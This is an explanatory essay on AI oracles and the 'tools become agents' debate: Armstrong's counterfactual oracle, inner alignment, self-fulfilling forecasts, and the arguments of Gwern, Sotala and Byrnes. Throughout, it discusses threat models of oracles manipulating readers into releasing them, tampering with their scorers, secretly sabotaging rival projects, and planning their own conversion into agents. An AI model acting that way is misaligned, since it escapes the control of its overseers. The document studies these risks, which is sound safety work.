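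Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Dai won the counterfactual prize, and he and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize. Dai had proposed using the oracle to predict crime, and William_S had proposed having it criticise plans. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, received $50 for a scheme in which the oracle predicts what a person would answer if they could ask it smaller questions, and Christiano received $50 for criticising that scheme. The largest of the smaller awards, $150, went to cousin_it for finding a flaw, involving messages from a future AI, in the whole approach.

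According to Armstrong, the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would have achieved if they had done it. The loss of usefulness is therefore serious but not total, since the oracle can still save people a great deal of time. However, an oracle whose score depends on resembling human work gets no higher score for doing better than people would have done.

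### The design as ordinary machine learning

Armstrong's mathematics describes an oracle that already gives the best possible answer. The 2019 post on problems with counterfactual oracles, and the discussion below it, dealt with how to train an oracle to that point. A program learns by trying out answers, and people read nearly all of them, so it might happen to produce a message that persuades someone to release it. One participant replied that the chance of producing such a message at random is infinitesimal, and that the reward gives the program no incentive to produce one.

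The critics also wondered what the design had added. Training the oracle on old data first would make up for the shortage of erasures, but developers already build most predictive software this way.

Dai's response in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* was to choose training cases at random and keep each answer secret until scoring. But these are precautions for supervised learning, and Armstrong had presented the oracle as a machine that pursues reward. In the contest discussion, Dai wondered whether it would ever make sense to imitate supervised learning with a reward-seeking machine instead of using supervised learning directly.

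Christiano asked Armstrong whether the oracle needed a reward function at all, or whether a simple sequence predictor, a program that continues a series of data, would do. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong replied that the predictor would do and that the counterfactual idea still works without a reward function.

This argument identifies no way for the counterfactual oracle to fail, so it does not refute the design. It does mean researchers could use the idea without calling anything an oracle.

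Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rorke were wrong, or at least misleading, to call their designs both safe and useful. He listed several dangers that erasures do not remove. An oracle that cannot predict a person exactly might instead predict something like a person with different values. It might conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will interfere with its training signal, and adjust its answers to suit them. It might also correctly predict that a hostile agent on the real Earth will take control of that signal.

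### Messages from a hostile future AI

The flaw that earned cousin_it $150 is a version of this last danger. Suppose that on Monday some operators ask an oracle what message they will write to themselves the following Monday if it stays silent. If it stayed silent, a hostile AI would appear on Friday and take over the computer they would have used to write the message. An accurate oracle therefore predicts the hostile AI's message, and the operators read it a week early. It might contain instructions that lead them to build the hostile AI immediately. This could happen even if the oracle has no bad motive and only predicts correctly.

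Several oracles can pass such a message further back in time. Suppose another oracle answered a similar question on the previous Thursday, and its forecast period includes the Monday when the operators read the dangerous message and start building. The hostile AI now arrives early enough to put a message in the Thursday forecast too. As long as the forecast periods overlap, cousin_it argued, such messages could come from decades ahead. He concluded that people should not use oracles that give long answers at all.

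Dai replied that this depends on how the hostile AI makes decisions. It exists in a world where the oracle's answer was erased, so nobody there read the message. Writing it can only help a counterpart in the world where people did read it. Philosophers and AI researchers study a similar choice in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a coin. On heads, they give you a large sum only if they predict that you would have paid them a small sum on tails. The coin lands tails, and they ask for the money. Paying is now a pure loss, though people disposed to pay do better on average. The hostile AI sends its message only if it is similarly disposed to accept a loss in its own world for a gain in another.

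Dai also thought a complete ban was too absolute, because oracles might still be the best option, depending on the odds. cousin_it agreed with both points.

Those odds vary a lot with the type of question. An oracle asked for the single most likely message must choose among a huge number of messages that people might write, each very improbable. If a hostile AI would always write the same message, that message could be the most likely one even if the AI had only a small chance of existing. A forecast of average rainfall is much less vulnerable, because an unlikely takeover barely changes the average and the operators can round off any digits that might hide a message. The objection is therefore strongest for the long, detailed answers that made the best contest entries attractive.

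The discussion produced several partial remedies. After an erasure, operators could stop using oracles for the period the erased forecast was meant to cover and compensate their customers from an insurance fund. This would break the chain, but it would not stop a hostile AI that arose by itself during that period. Limiting forecasts to a few minutes ahead would give such an AI almost no time to take over. People could also refuse to run an oracle during another oracle's forecast period, but, as cousin_it pointed out, this would require worldwide coordination, and people would always be tempted to bend the rule.

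Armstrong at first took some comfort in thinking that a chain of oracles could only hasten a hostile AI that was coming anyway, but he later noted an exception. Two oracles that reason about each other might each hide in their answers the design of an AI that would reward the other, and so create a hostile AI that would not otherwise have existed. This too depends on how the oracles make decisions. Restricting a low-bandwidth oracle to a short list of answers reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the oracle might avoid recommending whichever option would stop a hostile AI that was about to reward it.

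This problem still has no clean solution, but it arises only if a hostile AI, or a pair of oracles that reason in an unusual way, is a serious possibility within the forecast period.

### Whether training would produce an indifferent oracle

The arguments so far mostly depend on a finished oracle pursuing the reward its designers chose. Training does not guarantee this, because it selects a system that behaves well on the training questions, and that system may have learned a different goal that produces the same behaviour on those questions. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment.

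Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment under Dai's post. He pointed out that an oracle's score comes from a physical machine, and that nobody can grade an answer directly against what the designers had in mind. If the only protection is a scoring machine that is very hard to hack, the designers are again relying on strong containment for a system that is looking for a way out.

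Another commenter replied that ordinary training would not push a system towards hacking its scorer. Dai then considered two possible oracles, one that tries to bring its answer close to the true outcome and one that tries to make the scoring machine print a good number. The two behave identically until they get a chance to tamper, so the designers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. Even the first might try to change the outcome to match its answer. The designers need a system that reduces its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it can affect that outcome. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could produce it.

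Episodic reward has a similar problem. A commenter imagined a training method that scrambles the program whenever it fails a question and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Each decision depends only on the current question, but the programs that survive for a long time will be those that keep succeeding, including any that arrange easier questions for themselves later. Gradient descent, the standard method, instead makes small adjustments that improve the score on the current question, so Dai expected it to weed out a program that sacrificed its current score for later ones. Hubinger was less confident, because a program that aims to do well on later questions might be easier for training to find.

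Rubi and Johannes give the fullest treatment of the problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023). They consider an oracle trained on historical records that its own answers never affected, so the data cannot show what it should do once its answers have effects. Many policies fit the records equally well but would behave differently in use. Rubi and Johannes want a "consequence-blind" policy, under which the oracle ignores every connection between its answer and the world when it chooses the answer.

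Rubi and Johannes give an example of two policies that cannot be told apart from the records. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of some event makes 80% the correct probability, and announcing a 30% chance makes 30% correct. An oracle that maximises its expected score prefers to announce 80%, because the event is then easier to predict. Under a squared-error rule, its average error would be 0.16, compared with 0.21 if it announced 30%. An oracle that reports its honest estimate has no preference between the two. Rubi and Johannes think training may well favour the honest reporter, since it skips the step of working out which report would score best. They also think it plausible that an oracle would care only about the current question by default, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this.

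Even a properly trained counterfactual oracle can make self-fulfilling forecasts if somebody else has one too. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people still read the other's. If two such oracles made forecasts for the company in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, each would raise its forecast in response to the other's until both reached 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasures were supposed to rule out.

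Training both oracles to answer as if no oracle existed, or could exist, would prevent this. But there is no training data from such a world, and answers about it would often be of little use. Rubi and Johannes conclude that consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody yet knows how to train for it. Some counterfactuals are safer than any that developers know how to implement.

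Performative prediction is the machine-learning study of forecasts that alter what they forecast. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for models that perform well in the conditions the models themselves bring about. Many of them would consider an accurate forecast of 10.5 a success. Oracle researchers worried about how a powerful system would choose among such forecasts.

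Experiments have confirmed parts of this worry. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 people made the same choice five times. After each round they saw an AI's prediction, their own choice and their earnings. The AI followed a fixed policy, but people changed their choices in response to its predictions, which changed how accurate the predictions were. Even an arbitrary forecast can therefore start to come true. The AI had no incentive to exploit this effect, so the study is evidence about how people respond to forecasts but not about what training would produce.

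*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making predictors compete, scoring each only on how much it beats its rival. Steering people towards a more predictable outcome then helps both predictors equally, so neither gains from it. In toy experiments, this kind of training prevented manipulative predictions and removed ones that a system had already learned. The experiments suggest that developers can train against the incentive to manipulate without hiding any answers, but they cannot show whether a far more capable system would behave the same way.

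The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues met the same problem with Scientist AI, their proposal for a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they acknowledge that even a pure predictor might in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. The training rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) forbids developers to let anything a predictor causes after release influence which predictor they select. For example, they may not choose between two saved versions by comparing the versions' errors in real use. This removes the reward for influencing the world, and a predictor that completed such training would be honest. Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor before that point is still an open question.

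## What is the argument that tools become agents?

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and built an oracle that answered every question honestly, its owners could still give it a bank account and an email address and let it act on its own advice. Several critics expected owners to do something like this, and in 2016 the essayist Gwern summed up the expectation as "tool AIs want to be agent AIs". Armstrong had used almost the same words as a title two years earlier, and neither writer's argument depended on tools having desires.

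The slogan "tools become agents" covers three claims. The demand argument is that users, firms and armies will prefer AI that acts to AI that advises. The capability argument is that an AI that can choose actions also learns and reasons better than one that can't. The planning argument is that a tool's best plan for most goals would be to have itself turned into an agent. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a trading firm might buy agents for their speed even if they were no smarter than tools, and a tool's top-ranked plan might still be to have itself turned into an agent even if every government banned agents.

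### The demand argument

Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to make suggestions because, as far as he could tell, nearly all software worked that way or easily could. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky gave counterexamples. A computer reallocates memory without prompting the user for permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without displaying a suggestion on the dashboard. Factory robots do the work themselves, although engineers could instead have built bracelets with blinking lights that show workers where to move. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook such software because they mostly notice the programs that communicate with them.

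A designer can keep a person "in the loop" by requiring their approval before anything happens. Yudkowsky argued that this is usually not worthwhile, because getting the person's advice takes too many resources or improves the result too little. He allowed for exceptions, mostly in work that machines could not yet do alone. With some theorem-proving software, for instance, a mathematician suggests a route to the proof and the machine follows it, so the person acts as the oracle.

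He used this point only to explain why earlier researchers had not seen tool AI as the obvious design, and he said it held whether or not tool AI was the best design. His examples vary in how much harm a mistake can do. Nobody wants to approve every change to a computer's memory, because each one matters so little. Trading is a better comparison for a powerful oracle, since a bad order can be ruinous and firms automate their orders anyway.

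LessWrong readers made the argument in more everyday terms when they discussed Karnofsky's essay in 2012. One compared looking up the route to the airport on Google Maps with getting into a taxi and saying "Take me to the airport". The taxi is often more useful, so the reader expected people to build AI that works like the taxi. A system administrator described moving from tools to agents in his own work. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it answered reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Someone objected that the progression is hardly natural if a person has to bring it about. That is true, but the demand argument only requires that plenty of people will want to bring it about.

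Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he has revised since 2016, explains why the temptation should grow as AI improves. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If one step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. However large s gets, this can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Speeding up a step that takes half the time can at most double the output. Gwern also gives the example of a step that takes 10% of the time, and writes that perfecting it would raise output by at most 10%. The correct figure is about 11%, because 1/0.9 is 1.11, but this makes no difference to his argument.

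Suppose a machine takes ten minutes to find an answer and a person takes ten minutes to review it. Even if the machine were infinitely fast, the decision would still take ten minutes. The table shows how the owner's gain from dropping the review changes as the machine gets faster.

| Machine's time | Total with review | Total without review | Effect of dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times faster |
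| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 times faster |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times faster |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 101 times faster |

The reviewer works at the same speed throughout, but becomes a much bigger obstacle. An owner who would not risk running the machine unsupervised to double the speed might do it for a hundredfold increase. Hiring more reviewers would let the owner handle more decisions at once, but each decision would still wait ten minutes.

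Reviewers also have to improve the decisions, and Gwern doubts they always will. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level did well by choosing among several moves their programs suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare the programs' opening moves. Chess suits this argument unusually well because the program is designed to do exactly what the player wants, which is to win. The player never has to check whether the program is pursuing the wrong goal, but that may be why a person is reviewing an oracle's advice.

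Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep the reviewer. Gwern's first example of a tool is a program that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, which doctors then test on patients. If a trial takes two years and people spend a week reviewing the suggestion first, dropping the review saves less than 1% of the time. The pressure to remove people is strong where decisions are quick and frequent, as in trading or air defence, and weak where another step is slow anyway. Many of the scientific questions that people hoped to ask an oracle involve slow steps like this.

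Gwern expected buyers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. He conceded that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption, though he thought there would always be pressure to adopt them. So even his version of the demand argument does not show that rules against agents must fail, that oracles are useless, or that nobody will use them.

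The argument applies to oracles at least as strongly as to tools, because a tool gives its user a plan to carry out, while the user of an oracle that only forecasts must also make the plan.

### Why owners might release a confined AI

The argument so far has mostly concerned ordinary products, but Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, applied it to machines that their makers had deliberately confined. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he points out that confinement requires people who want to keep the machine confined. One careful group's success may achieve little if another group later builds a similar AI and sets it free.

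Sotala discusses money and competition at greater length than his other reasons. A company might do better with an AI in charge, since the AI could take in more information than human managers and would be free of office politics. Once one company does this, its rivals may have to follow or lose business. He expected the pressure to begin with limited programs and grow as they became more general, so there might never be a single moment when anybody decides to release a dangerous machine. A reader of Armstrong's later post had the same worry and asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

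Fear of malfunctions should slow this down. Sotala thought it would restrain large, established companies most, which would give start-ups a reason to take the risk and overtake them. He mentioned Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Since firms trust programs with such sums despite the danger, he expected some to put their business under an AI's control if the possible profit was large enough. The example supports him only partly, because Knight Capital's loss fell on the firm, whereas a superintelligent machine could harm everyone. That gives a reckless owner less reason to hold back, but it also gives governments much more reason to intervene.

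Armies face similar pressure. Sotala cites an American plan to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would supervise the weapon and intervene only if something went wrong. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A slower defence would have missed the missile, so there was reason to rely on the computer even without believing that it had better judgement than a person.

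Owners might also release an AI for reasons other than profit. They might consider its confinement cruel, or see it as something like their child. They might be confident, rightly or wrongly, that it was too weak to do harm or that it shared human values. Someone dying or losing a war might rationally prefer a small chance of rescue by a dangerous AI to near-certain death. Sotala developed the argument in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), and his summary of it, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), adds criminals and terrorists to the list.

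He calls these scenarios "disjunctive" because any one of them would be enough. Even if most owners are careful, the chance that at least one releases its AI can be high. If 20 groups each had a confined AI and an independent 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real groups would not decide independently, since they would watch one another and might all be subject to the same law. A disaster at one laboratory could make the others more cautious, and a success could make them reckless.

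Technical work on oracles doesn't address most of these reasons. An erasure event removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers into releasing it, but these owners are already willing to release it. Good safety work could even make a release more likely by convincing them that the oracle is harmless.

Sotala also describes a scenario in which an AI stays confined but ends up in control. The AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong. Employees who ignore it risk their jobs if they turn out to be wrong, but nobody will blame them for following it. In Sotala's most dramatic version, Google follows an AI adviser on products and strategy and becomes too powerful for society to stop, while code the adviser wrote secretly sabotages rival AI projects.

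A more modest case is a robot that detects snipers and points them out to soldiers. Sotala argues that if the soldiers trust the robot completely, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving it a gun would only save them from pulling the trigger. Without the gun, the robot still fits the definition of an oracle, because it affects the world only through what it tells people. An oracle's owners can therefore lose control of their decisions without turning it into an agent.

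### The capability argument

Gwern argued that a system confined to answering questions will also tend to be less intelligent, because choosing actions helps a machine learn and think. He considered this the more important half of his essay. If he is right, a cautious owner who keeps an oracle will tend to get worse answers, as well as the delay described in the demand argument.

Gwern uses "action" to mean almost any choice a program makes about its own work. A program that recognises images can choose which part of a picture to examine closely and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to study. An automated search can choose the program's design, such as the number of layers in a neural network. The program might also request new data or run experiments in the physical world. Gwern reviewed a large body of machine-learning research to show that each kind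 of choice can improve performance.

A program that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it learns from labelled points picked at random, it needs about a thousand. If it chooses the points itself, it can start in the middle, see which half contains the change, and halve the remaining stretch each time. Ten points are enough, because halving the line ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this form, in which the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the error that the user will accept. Real problems are seldom this simple, but they often contain many examples from which a program learns almost nothing.

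Some skills are hard to learn from a fixed collection of data. Gwern describes a robot arm that has to learn to grip objects. A record of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program couldn't learn from it which movements work. A robot that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can gradually improve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

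Gwern also gives a commercial example. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to a method that also considers how a recommendation affects what the user does later. In a 2019 talk, the project's lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained that the system could now "lead the users toward a different state". This is good evidence that such systems can be more profitable. But the improvement came from influencing people, which Armstrong designed his oracles not to gain from. It is debatable whether the change made the system more intelligent or only gave it a different task.

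Gwern supports the general claim with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except communicating. Where other actions don't help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the set open to an agent, and J measures how well a strategy performs, then T is contained in A, and so

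max J over A ≥ max J over T

The best choice from a longer list cannot be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. This is mathematically true, but it compares only the best possible strategies, and a real system has to find its strategy through training. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the initial loss. For example, an experiment that loses five points now and improves every later answer by one point is worthwhile only if more than five answers are still to come.

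The proof also has to use the same measure of success, J, for both systems. If J counts only correct answers, it omits any harm an agent might do while finding them, and a buyer who cares about that harm could reasonably choose the tool. The proof does not show that the agent has any advantage, let alone a large one, because the two sides of the inequality may be equal. Gwern acknowledged that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent. He also admitted that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train, though he expected them to win in the long run.

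The evidence for particular kinds of choice is stronger than the proof, but an oracle can make most of those choices too, because it can still decide how to think about a question.

| What the system chooses | Example | Must an oracle give it up? |
|---|---|---|
| How to process a question | Spending longer on the hard part of an image | No |
| How to learn from existing data | Studying the most informative examples | No |
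| How to design a better version of itself | Changing the number of layers in its network | No, if people check and install the new version |
| Which new data to collect | Searching the internet for a useful picture | Yes, unless people approve the search |
| What to do in the physical world | Trying out ways to grip an object | Yes |

Gwern would reply that these levels have no firm boundary, and that a program can do more when it controls more of them. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a harmless tool, but Gwern points out that drivers act on its directions, which changes the traffic, and that the resulting data flows back to Google. He supposes that Google also runs constant experiments on its users to increase usage. In his view, the complete system has become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward, even though its designers meant it to be a tool. This seems to describe the business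 around the software fairly, but it does not show that the part that calculates routes has changed.

The capability argument has more force against the counterfactual oracle than against oracles in general. A random device picks the answers this oracle learns from, so it cannot choose the questions that would teach it most. Because its reward is episodic, it also has no reason to give a worse answer now to learn something useful for next time. Training on old data would make up for some of this, but developers cannot remove the restrictions without losing the safety they provide. The oracle may be less capable than an agent with the same computing power, though how much less is an empirical question that cannot be settled by Gwern's proof.

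### The planning argument

The previous two arguments are about what people will choose to build, while Armstrong's is about what a finished tool would recommend, even if its owners fully intended to keep it a tool.

Armstrong first made the argument in 2012, in *Tools versus agents*, writing that "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences". A tool that searches for the best way to reach a goal will consider every resource its users could use, including the tool itself, which is a superintelligent AI. Plans such as creating another AI with the right motivations, or hacking the tool out of its restrictions, should therefore score very well. Even an ordinary plan usually works better if the tool oversees it, so plans that keep bringing people back for more advice will score higher than plans that don't.

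Armstrong added that requiring human cooperation affects which plans a tool proposes. For example, an agent could start carrying out a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. If a tool proposed the same plan, even in disguise, it would fail because people would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. This makes a tool somewhat safer, but it also means that the highest-scoring plans are the ones people won't stop, either because they are good or because nobody sees the problem until too late. He warned that people who ask for plans that will succeed are therefore asking for plans they will find irresistible.

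Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, reduced this to a few steps:

1. A user asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal.
2. The plan must stay within the resources of whoever controls the tool, such as money, energy and social influence.
3. The best plans use those resources as effectively as possible.
4. The tool is itself one of the resources, and it is uniquely effective.
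5. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

The more intelligent the tool is, the better this plan becomes. The plan need not be explicit. It might be a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or that copies its software into a new machine. It might also ensure that people always consult the tool and follow its recommendations, which Armstrong described as an indirect way of making it an agent. Sotala's company adviser could end up in the same position merely by giving good advice.

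Armstrong called this a "somewhat weaker" argument, and his readers debated it. One wrote that nobody who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells gets the route to Timbuktu. The reader argued that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on forever. Another participant answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the tool, not what the plan does after people adopt it.

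Both had a point, because the conclusion depends on what the tool searches through. Google Maps compares only routes, so it cannot recommend becoming a self-driving car. To recommend its own conversion into an agent, a tool must be able to consider almost any kind of plan and model itself well enough to predict what it would achieve as an agent. Its scoring of plans must also ignore the dangers. If the user's instructions heavily penalize creating a new agent, the plan may no longer rank first, but people would then have to define "agent" well enough to cover every disguised version.

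Even then, somebody has to carry out the plan. If the plan is openly "turn me into an agent", the owner is warned and can refuse. The danger is greatest when the user cannot understand the plan, or when the tool's scoring rewards it for getting the plan adopted. In the discussion, Armstrong said it was easy to construct a toy situation in which a tool's top plan is to become an agent. He wrote that the real question was how far this carries over to the real world, and he expected answering it to be a much longer project.

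Bostrom described a related danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Gwern quotes. A sophisticated program might plan its own search for an answer, and that plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The program would act before reporting anything, so users would have no chance to reject the plan. Bostrom concluded that it would then be better to build an agent openly, since its programmers could more easily see which criteria determined its behaviour. Tallinn had feared something similar in 2011. The danger applies to any oracle that has to search for its answers, if the search can affect something outside the program.

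Armstrong, the leading researcher on oracles, directed his own, narrower argument at tools. In his 2012 post, he concluded that an oracle was the "more sensible" option. He repeated the argument in 2014 and later worked on the counterfactual oracle, so he evidently did not regard it as a reason to give up on machines that answer questions.

His preference makes sense for the oracles he went on to design. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward from what its readers do, and a low-bandwidth oracle cannot answer "turn me into an agent" unless its operators have put that on the list of allowed answers. But the protection comes from the questions and the rewards, not from calling the machine an oracle. One of Armstrong's readers said in 2012 that a tool, as he described it, was essentially an oracle whose task is to propose plans, and that the same problems seemed to affect oracles in general.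 If people ask an oracle for the best plan and reward it when the plan succeeds, the planning argument applies in full.

Dai's later contest entry falls somewhere between the two. A counterfactual oracle that predicts what a committee would recommend produces plans, but it does not search for the most effective one. If its answer is to turn the oracle into an agent, that is because the committee members would have recommended doing so themselves.

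## How did defenders of oracles answer the argument?

Armstrong did more than anyone to design safe oracles, but neither his design paper nor his posts about tools answer the demand argument. In the paper, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the machine is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get it released, because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. They don't assume the worst about the owners. The closest they come is remarking that it isn't clear what precautions people would take when using an oracle. They never ask whether anyone would choose an oracle over an agent, or what would happen to an owner whose competitors chose agents.

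In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong asked whether anyone was likely to build a superintelligent tool at all. He thought tools were very effective for finding a route between two towns, but that an agent would be "much more useful" for complex plans involving research and experiments. He also suspected that developers might have to give a superintelligent AI goals at some point while building it, and would then have to make sure they had removed them. Both are reasons to expect agents rather than tools, and they apply about equally to oracles. Yet he recommended oracles a few lines later without explaining why people would be content with one.

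The subject came up again under *Tools want to become agents*, when a reader described the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as a natural progression in automating any process. Someone, probably Armstrong, thanked the reader for "another good point" and did not dispute it. Armstrong knew about competition, since *Thinking inside the box* had given it as a reason to have a partial solution ready early. He may have thought that predicting what owners would do was a task for others.

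Most of those who replied accepted that there would be pressure to build agents, but they disagreed about whether people could resist that pressure, act before it led to agents, or cope with its effects.

### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who had begun writing about AI safety, published his defence of oracle research on 7 August 2019, labelling it "low confidence" and offering it for discussion. He granted Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle, but assumed for the sake of argument that researchers had solved this problem. He disputed an argument he found in Gwern's essay that agents can do more than oracles, and do it better and faster, so society would have to agree never to build agents, which would be very hard. Byrnes thought this argument was "backwards", because restricting AI to oracles would make agreement easier.

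Byrnes first addressed the complaint that oracles would be too weak. He proposed bootstrapping, which means using a safe but limited AI to help design a more powerful safe one. People can ask an oracle how it could be improved, make the changes themselves, and then ask the improved version the same question. They can also ask it how to design a safe agent. He thought most of Gwern's reasons depended on self-improving systems being more powerful, and that bootstrapping would let oracles improve too, with a person involved at every step.

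A commenter found this puzzling because an oracle that can reason about technology nobody has invented is already extremely capable, so the hard part would be building it rather than improving it. Bootstrapping could start with a weaker oracle and make it more intelligent, but it would keep the delay that gave owners a reason to prefer agents. If people need a month to check and install each new version, they get twelve versions a year, while an agent that redesigned itself every day would get through 365.

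Byrnes then argued that people will have to coordinate no matter what they build, because for every safe design there is likely to be a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will achieve less than one that ignores them, so somebody will always be tempted to remove the restriction. At some point technical solutions will no longer be enough, and people will have to agree to stop. Byrnes proposed stopping at oracles, since they could already help people develop new technology and think more clearly about their decisions.

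This is a good reply to anyone who rejects oracles in favour of a carefully restricted agent, because that plan needs an agreement too. But it doesn't show that the two agreements would be equally hard to keep. People who stop at oracles give up more, so they have more reason to cheat. Byrnes gave two arguments that the stricter agreement would still be easier to enforce.

One argument for allowing oracles but not agents was that it would leave a higher technical barrier between the permitted systems and the forbidden ones. If a laboratory had an agent that could do almost anything but asked permission first, a rogue employee could probably disable the code that made it ask, and then set it to pursue the employee's own goals. With an oracle, the employee would first have to turn it into an agent. Byrnes conceded that this was "probably not that high a barrier", and that its height would depend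 on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it.

Byrnes also argued that auditors could check a simple rule. He suggested "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen". A rule for agents would have to define how small an agent's side effects must be, and he expected any such definition to be complicated, blurry and unenforceable. He did not claim that his rule would be easy to enforce everywhere and forever, or that it would remove every threat to human survival.

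Whether the simpler rule is better depends on how much more cheating inspectors would catch. A developer who cares only about gain will break a rule if

g > d × p

where g is the benefit of breaking it, d is the chance of detection, and p is the penalty. Suppose an unrestricted agent is worth 100 to its owner, a restricted agent 90 and an oracle 40, and the penalty is 100. If the law permits restricted agents, cheating gains the owner 10, so inspectors need only a 10% chance of catching it. If the law permits only oracles, cheating gains 60 and they need a 60% chance. Byrnes gave reasons to expect better detection but did not estimate the extra temptation. The calculation also assumes that somebody could still impose the penalty afterwards, which might not be true if the forbidden agent took over the world.

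For his last argument, Byrnes quoted Christiano's view that a solution need only last until people have replaced all their current thinking about AI, because there is little point in planning further ahead. On this view, a ban on agents that would collapse after thirty years could still be good enough if people needed it for ten. Byrnes said he hated the argument and called it a "cop-out" that excused going ahead with no plan, but he admitted that it seemed to contain some truth.

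### Whether people could keep to the rule

One commenter pointed out that, read literally, Byrnes's rule about pixels would prevent a computer from running at all, because a computer has to change the voltages in its own transistors, and that its answers also change the brains of the people who read them. Inspectors could reasonably ignore the changes to transistors, but the effects on readers would be harder to dismiss. Another commenter quoted Sotala's book chapter and pointed out that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice. A company whose managers always followed their AI adviser would comply with the rule, and an auditor who confirmed that the adviser only displayed text might still not find out who was running the company.

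This second commenter also doubted that anyone could say which systems the rule covered. Suppose a company has profited from every upgrade to its automated systems for years, and someone then announces that the next upgrade would create a general intelligence, which must not act by itself. The commenter expected the company to do everything it could to argue that the system was still "narrow" AI, meaning software with a limited range of abilities, especially if stopping would help a competitor. Governments seem unlikely to restrict narrow AI, and without a clear boundary they can't restrict general AI either.

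Byrnes wanted to outlaw only general AI agents that model the world, while leaving robots and other narrow systems legal, but he admitted that he wasn't sure how to draw that line. This is a serious problem for his plan. His rule is clear about what a general AI may do, but inspectors would first have to decide whether a system was a general AI, and its owner would have a strong incentive to deny it.

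A reader asked whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would stop being an oracle if it could call a hospital as well as report the weather. Byrnes answered that it would definitely be an agent. He wrote that an oracle probably wouldn't have an internet connection, although a properly designed one would choose not to use the connection even if it had one. His definition is consistent, but the example also shows that adding one capability can turn an oracle into an agent, and why a user might want that capability.

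Another reader suggested regulating computer chips instead of software. Only a few factories make advanced chips, supercomputers are expensive, and large installations use enough electricity to attract attention. If dangerous AI needs much more computing power than ordinary businesses do, governments could limit it without inspecting every program or defining general intelligence. The reader warned that this could backfire by creating a "hardware overhang", a large supply of computing power that AI developers have not yet been able to use. If the limits failed, AI might advance very quickly.

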